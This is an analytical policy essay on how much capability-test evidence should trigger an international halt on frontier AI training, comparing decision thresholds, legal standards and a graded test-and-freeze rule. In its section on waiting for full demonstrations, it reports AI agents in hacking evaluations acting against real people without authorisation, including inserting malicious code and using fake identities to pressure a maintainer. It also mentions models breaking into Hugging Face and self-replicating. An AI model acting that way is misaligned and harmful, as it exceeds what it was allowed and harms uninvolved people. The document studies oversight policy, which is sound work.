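If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, states should halt when p is above 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, they should halt when p is above 9%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, when p is above 1%.

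M includes only the harm that a halt would prevent. Stopping training doesn't recall a model whose weights anyone can already download, and it may not stop a developer who trains in secret. If a miss would do ten times as much damage as a false alarm but a halt would prevent only half of that damage, M is 5F and the threshold rises from 9% to 17%.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 models have the dangerous capability. Nineteen of those 20 (95%) pass the component tests, as do 32 of the other 80 (40%). Of the 51 models that pass, 19 have the capability, so a pass raises the probability that a model has it from 20% to about 37%.

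A 37% chance that the danger is real is too low to justify a halt if a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, but it is easily enough if a miss is ten times as harmful, even though 63% of such halts would be false alarms.

In the ten-to-one case, however, the original 20% was already above the 9% threshold, so states had reason to halt before anyone ran a test. Testing is still useful there because only one of the 49 models that fail is capable, so a failure lowers the probability to 2% and removes the case for a halt. With these numbers, the result affects the decision if a miss is between about 1.7 and 48 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, states should not halt even after a pass, and above it they should halt even after a failure.

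States could agree on all the test results and still disagree about what to do. A government that starts with a probability of 5% would reach 11% after a pass, while one that starts at 50% would reach 70%. They may also disagree about the consequences of acting or not acting. If the treaty required its agency to act above some probability, states would reopen both arguments at every finding. It would be more practical for negotiators to use the formula while drafting the treaty and specify in the text which test results lead to which response.

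### When too many models pass

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends mostly on what share of incapable models also pass. The table varies only that share and keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Incapable models that pass | Probability of capability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 1% |
| 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 70% | 25% | 4% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

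In the last row, capable and incapable models pass equally often, so the test can't distinguish them. A saturated test, such as RAND's set of hacking tasks, is nearly as uninformative.

Models can saturate a test in less time than states take to negotiate a treaty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives two examples from outside security. Models went from low single digits to saturation on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. If a treaty named particular tests and took two years to come into force, its trigger for a halt might mean very little by then. The agency would need the power to replace tests without new negotiations.

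More component tests don't necessarily help. If an evaluator treated ten passes as ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the pass in the example, the probability would rise from 20% to more than 99.9%. But models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so incapable models that pass one will often pass the rest, and ten passes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The evaluator would have to know how often incapable models pass all ten. Few models have taken both the component tests and a test of the whole operation, so nobody can yet estimate this well.

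### Reasons to act on partial evidence

One reason to accept partial demonstrations is lack of time. On AISI's simulated networks, about two months passed between a model getting halfway and a model finishing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent figures, called on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, no agreement with a halt trigger is in force. If states start to negotiate only after a warning, even a year's notice may not be enough.

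That is mainly an argument for agreeing on the response in advance. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra within days of its first worrying results because it didn't need anyone else's consent. If states had already agreed on the tests, the length of a freeze and who decides, they could act within weeks of stronger evidence and would have less need to rely on weak evidence. Reaching that agreement would take time, though, and states would also need ways to check that others had stopped.

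Some harms are also irreversible, which raises M in the formula. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organiser of the Global Call, as saying that the aim was to prevent such risks "before they happen" rather than react to a major incident. A stolen copy of a model's weights or an engineered virus may be impossible to recover, whereas developers can resume a halted training run, even if they lose months.

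Holding back one model is often a less disruptive way to prevent irreversible harm than stopping all frontier training. A developer can delay a release and tighten security around the weights while tests continue. This doesn't work for every risk. OpenAI was still testing the models internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so delaying their release would not have prevented the break-in.

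Waiting for a full demonstration can also be dangerous because the test itself may do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access to make the test realistic. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases vigilant people had narrowly prevented the agents from succeeding.

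An agency that required a full demonstration could find its testers unable to provide one when a decision was due. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August and did not announce that it could resume most of its testing until 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was therefore still in force when OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after similar incidents.

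Safer tests solve much of this problem in cybersecurity. AISI tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Six weeks after it resumed testing, it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Biology has no equivalent solution, so partial evidence is hardest to avoid there. However, the trial with 153 novices suggests that partial evidence in biology is also a poor guide to practical success.

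### Reasons to wait

The main reason for waiting is the composition gap. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Evaluators need a clear pass or fail, so component tests are usually easy to check and tend to measure the kind of work AI does best.

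How much the composition gap weakens a halt finding depends on the operation. Breaking into a network is long and untidy, but an intruder gets frequent feedback because each command either works or fails. A biologist may wait days to learn that a cell culture has died and still not know why. A pass on component tests should therefore count for more in hacking than in biology, and states shouldn't apply the same discount in every field.

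A false alarm would also delay useful research everywhere, including defensive work that relies on the same abilities as an attack. According to Anthropic's June statement, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. Developers could keep using existing models for this work during a halt on training, so the loss would be limited to the additional flaws that better models would have found.

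Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide time, but they want AI risk management to rely more on society's resilience. Resilience lowers M. If companies repaired flaws fast enough to make a miss only as bad as a false alarm, instead of ten times as bad, the threshold for a halt would rise from 9% to 50%. But resilience takes time to build, and resilience in some countries doesn't protect the rest.

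Rivals may suspect that a finding is a way to gain an advantage. A country whose companies are behind benefits from stopping everyone, so it may accept weak evidence, while the leading country has an incentive to reject even strong evidence. Whoever secretly continues during a halt could take the lead, and Anthropic warns in its statement that training runs are easy to hide. Companies face similar suspicion. Anthropic published its statement about a week after it filed confidentially to go public, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the timing made some observers wonder whether the company was trying to create hype.

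More passes on the same country's tests won't remove this suspicion. A rival would have more reason to accept a result that its own experts had reproduced, so testers from more than one country would need access to the model. Access depends on politics as well as the company. The United States had asked its developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release, but reversed this in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

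Finally, an agency that raises many false alarms will lose credibility. In the invented example, if it declared every model that passed the component tests dangerous, it would be wrong 32 times out of 51. After a few such findings, governments would probably ignore it even when it was right. It could reduce the problem by claiming less at first, for example that a model has passed enough component tests to require a full test. That claim would still be true if the model then failed the full test.

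### What current proposals leave open

Some proposals limit the computation used in training instead of relying on capability findings. One proposed international agreement, for example, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, whether or not anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. States couldn't use disputes about the composition gap to avoid compliance, although they could still hide a training run.

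Such a cap imposes the burden of a halt from the start. In terms of the formula, its supporters think the probability of danger is above the threshold before any tests. With the 20% prior in the example, that is reasonable only if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. A cap also does not restrict models that are already available, such as the one that powered Guan and colleagues' computer worm. Better scaffolds and larger running budgets can make an existing model more dangerous without new training.

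The Global Call does not specify how much evidence a halt should require. Its organisers suggest possible prohibitions, such as the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but they endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This example prohibits release, so it could still allow a company to keep training such agents. A signatory could therefore support the Call and oppose any halt based on component tests.

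In its June statement, Anthropic writes that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but doesn't propose answers. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The statement is more favourable to a pause than Dario Amodei's later essay.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact contains no halt trigger, but its guardrail on independent checks could provide some of the testing that a trigger would need. The Prime Minister's Office has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. A trigger based on tests of unreleased models would especially need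 that support, because the most capable of these models belong mainly to American companies, and the leading downloadable models are Chinese.

### Two legal standards of evidence

International law has dealt with similar choices in other fields. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires "fully conclusive" evidence when one state accuses another of something exceptionally grave. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the Court applied this standard both to whether genocide had occurred and to whether Serbia was responsible for it. It found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it. Opinio Juris (2026), a blog on international law, argues that the standard's design makes findings of genocide rare.

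The Court gives no percentage for "fully conclusive". If it meant 95%, the formula would imply that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That ratio might be appropriate when a court is deciding whether a state committed genocide. For a dangerous AI capability, most people who favour a halt think a miss would be worse than a false alarm. Component tests would almost never meet such a standard, and even a completed simulation might not, because a sceptical state could object that it included no defenders.

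The same judgment sets a lower threshold for prevention. A state's duty to act begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A halt finding is closer to this duty than to a verdict, because it is meant to prevent harm and needn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The "fully conclusive" standard would suit a finding under the halt treaty that a state had secretly continued training during a halt.

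The burden of proof would also need to change. At the ICJ, the state that brings a case has to prove it, and the Court must reject an unconvincing case even if the other side offers no evidence, according to Just Security. An AI developer controls its model and much of the evidence about it. If the agency bore the same burden, a developer could prevent a finding by refusing access.

Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures is more permissive. The agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and disease. A country must normally base these rules on science, but when the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets it adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information it has. It must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

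These duties are enforceable. In 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan over a testing requirement for imported fruit, because Japan had not sought the additional information or reviewed the requirement within a reasonable time. Without these duties, a government could justify a temporary measure with weak evidence and then keep it indefinitely.

A short AI freeze could follow the same pattern, with two changes. A country can adopt a sanitary measure by itself, but a freeze would require rivals to act together, so they would need a way to verify it. "A reasonable time" would also be too vague in a field where capabilities can jump within four months, as they did on Palisade's replication task. The treaty would therefore have to set a date when the freeze would end unless the agency had obtained better evidence.

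### A graded rule

States could combine these standards by matching their response to the amount of evidence. If a model passed the component tests, its developer would have to submit it to an independent chained test, in which it would attempt the component tasks in sequence, using its own earlier results. States could also freeze the training of more capable models for up to, say, 60 days while they waited for the result. They could impose a longer halt only if the model passed the chained test.

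Individual companies have briefly paused AI training before. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*), and Anthropic had paused some by the start of September (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). These pauses show that developers can stop and restart training, but neither company had to prove to a foreign government that it had stopped.

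The invented example shows why the intermediate step is useful. Suppose that 70% of capable models pass the chained test and 5% of incapable ones do, including among models that have already passed the component tests. Suppose also that the freeze costs 5% as much as a false alarm and prevents any harm in the meantime. If a miss and a false alarm cost one unit each, the expected costs at a probability of 37% are:

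- 0.63 for an immediate halt;
- 0.37 for carrying on without a test;
- 0.19 for a freeze and a test, followed by a halt only if the model passes.

If missing a capable model counts as a loss of ten units, the expected loss from an immediate halt is still 0.63, but the expected loss from a freeze and test is now 1.2, because the test misses 30% of capable models. The freeze and test would then be better than an immediate halt only if the chained test missed fewer than about 15% of capable models. A careless test would therefore be worse than no test if it led states to lift a freeze too soon.

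For this reason, the treaty would need rules about the quality of tests, starting with coverage. Component results should lead to a chained test only if the model has passed every component of at least one complete route through the operation. A team that didn't divide the operation into components should look for missing components and ways around obstacles. For a longer halt, the chained test should cover the operation from the initial break-in to the final goal, or the agency should explain why the model would probably succeed at the untested parts.

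Evaluators should also identify the bottleneck and test it at realistic difficulty. An average score across many easy pieces shouldn't count. If a real attacker gets only one try at the bottleneck, the score should be the success rate per try, not whether any of ten tries succeeded. At least one test of the bottleneck should be hard enough that models known to lack the capability usually fail it.

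Elicitation rules should ensure that a model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks the capability. Testers should remove refusals, use the best available scaffold and give the model at least the budget that a serious attacker could afford. If the model is still making progress when its budget runs out, the test isn't finished. The developer should disclose any stronger results it has obtained, since it has spent more time than anyone else getting good performance from the model.

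A second team, preferably from a rival country, should repeat the chained test in a fresh copy of the environment. Agents in AISI's July incident reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind, so a second run on the same system might not be independent. States should also agree in advance on how often a model has to succeed. Attackers can often try more than once, so the threshold could be fairly low, such as clear evidence of a true success rate above 10%. Three successes in ten runs wouldn't be enough, because the 95% confidence interval begins at 7%. If two teams each had three successes in ten runs, that would be enough, because the combined interval would begin at 12%.

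The freeze should end automatically if the test doesn't support a longer halt, but a developer shouldn't be able to end it by delaying the test. If a developer refused access, its training could remain frozen after everyone else's resumed. The agency would have to meet deadlines too. Since a range like Zero Energy takes months to build, the tests must be ready before a model triggers them.

Biology needs a different arrangement, because a trial like the one with novices would take far longer than a 60-day freeze. If researchers ran trials regularly, as Righetti proposes, the agency could rely on the most recent one and use the freeze only to check how much a new model differs from the models tested. For a longer halt, the agency would need evidence that people using models succeed at the physical bottleneck more often than people without them.

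### How the rule would have worked in three past cases

The table compares this graded rule with a simpler one that orders a long halt as soon as a model passes the component tests. The comparison assumes the agency had the relevant component results at the time, although researchers published some of them only later.

| Case | Long halt after component passes | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, April 2025 | No halt, because models failed some pieces | No chained test, for the same reason |
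| Biology, mid-2025 | Halt | Chained test and perhaps a freeze, but no long halt |
| Network intrusion, February 2026 | Halt | Chained test and perhaps a freeze, but no long halt |

In April 2025, an outside team reviewing RepliBench under the graded rule might have noticed that an agent doesn't need to pass the identity check or steal guarded weights if it can break into computers and use a downloadable model. But models also had trouble setting up a lasting deployment from scratch, so the team would still not have found a complete route to replication. If replication includes keeping copies running against active opposition, no model has demonstrated it since, and neither rule is known to have given a wrong result.

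If it was enough under the treaty for an AI to break into a machine and leave a working copy of some model there, both rules were slow. Claude Opus 4, released a month later, did this in 2 of 36 runs. That rate is below the 10% standard for a long halt, but it would have been good to order a chained test.

The verdict on biology depends on whether the agency counted plasmid design, which models struggled with, as a required component. If it assumed that users could do this themselves, models had passed the remaining component tests by mid-2025 and the simple rule would have ordered a halt. The novice trial, the closest to a chained test, had a null result, so the halt would have been a false alarm about beginners, as far as a trial of that size can show. The graded rule would have caused at most an unnecessary freeze, which would have ended on schedule months before the results came out.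 The rule would therefore have reached the right answer without evidence from the trial.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all of RAND's tasks but never finished The Last Ones, AISI's chained test, so the simple rule would have produced a false alarm about what the model could do. The graded rule would have required the chained test, and the freeze would probably then have expired. However, models were still making progress at AISI's token limit, so the elicitation rule would first have required longer runs. Nobody has published longer runs for Opus 4.6, so it could be wrong to call the alarm false.

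If the trigger is a capability that a model has now, the simple rule raised two false alarms in the three cases. The graded rule led to no mistaken long halts, though it may have caused two unnecessary freezes. Neither rule had a known miss under the strict definition of replication.

If the trigger is a capability that some model will have within six months, the February halt would have been justified, because Mythos Preview completed the range in April and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. That leaves the simple rule with one error, a false alarm in biology, while the graded rule has one miss, in network intrusion. Under the looser definition of replication, both rules would also have missed Opus 4.

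The coverage requirement could have delayed the graded rule further. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, which would have met the 10% standard if a second team had confirmed it. But the range started inside the network and had no defenders, so an agency that insisted on testing every stage would still have been waiting when the Hugging Face break-in happened. To avoid this delay, a treaty could let the agency combine a range result with separate evidence about breaking into a network, and accept a well-documented real intrusion in place of a chained test.

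These three cases are an easy test of the graded rule, because anyone drafting a rule now knows how they turned out. A rule that ignored component tests and waited for a full demonstration would also have ordered no long halt on any of the three dates, and it would have avoided a freeze. The graded rule could do better only if the chained tests it ordered led to faster decisions later, which would require the agency to keep testing after the first failure. If the agency had tested each new frontier model before release from February 2026 onwards, it could have learned before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April that the model could finish the range.
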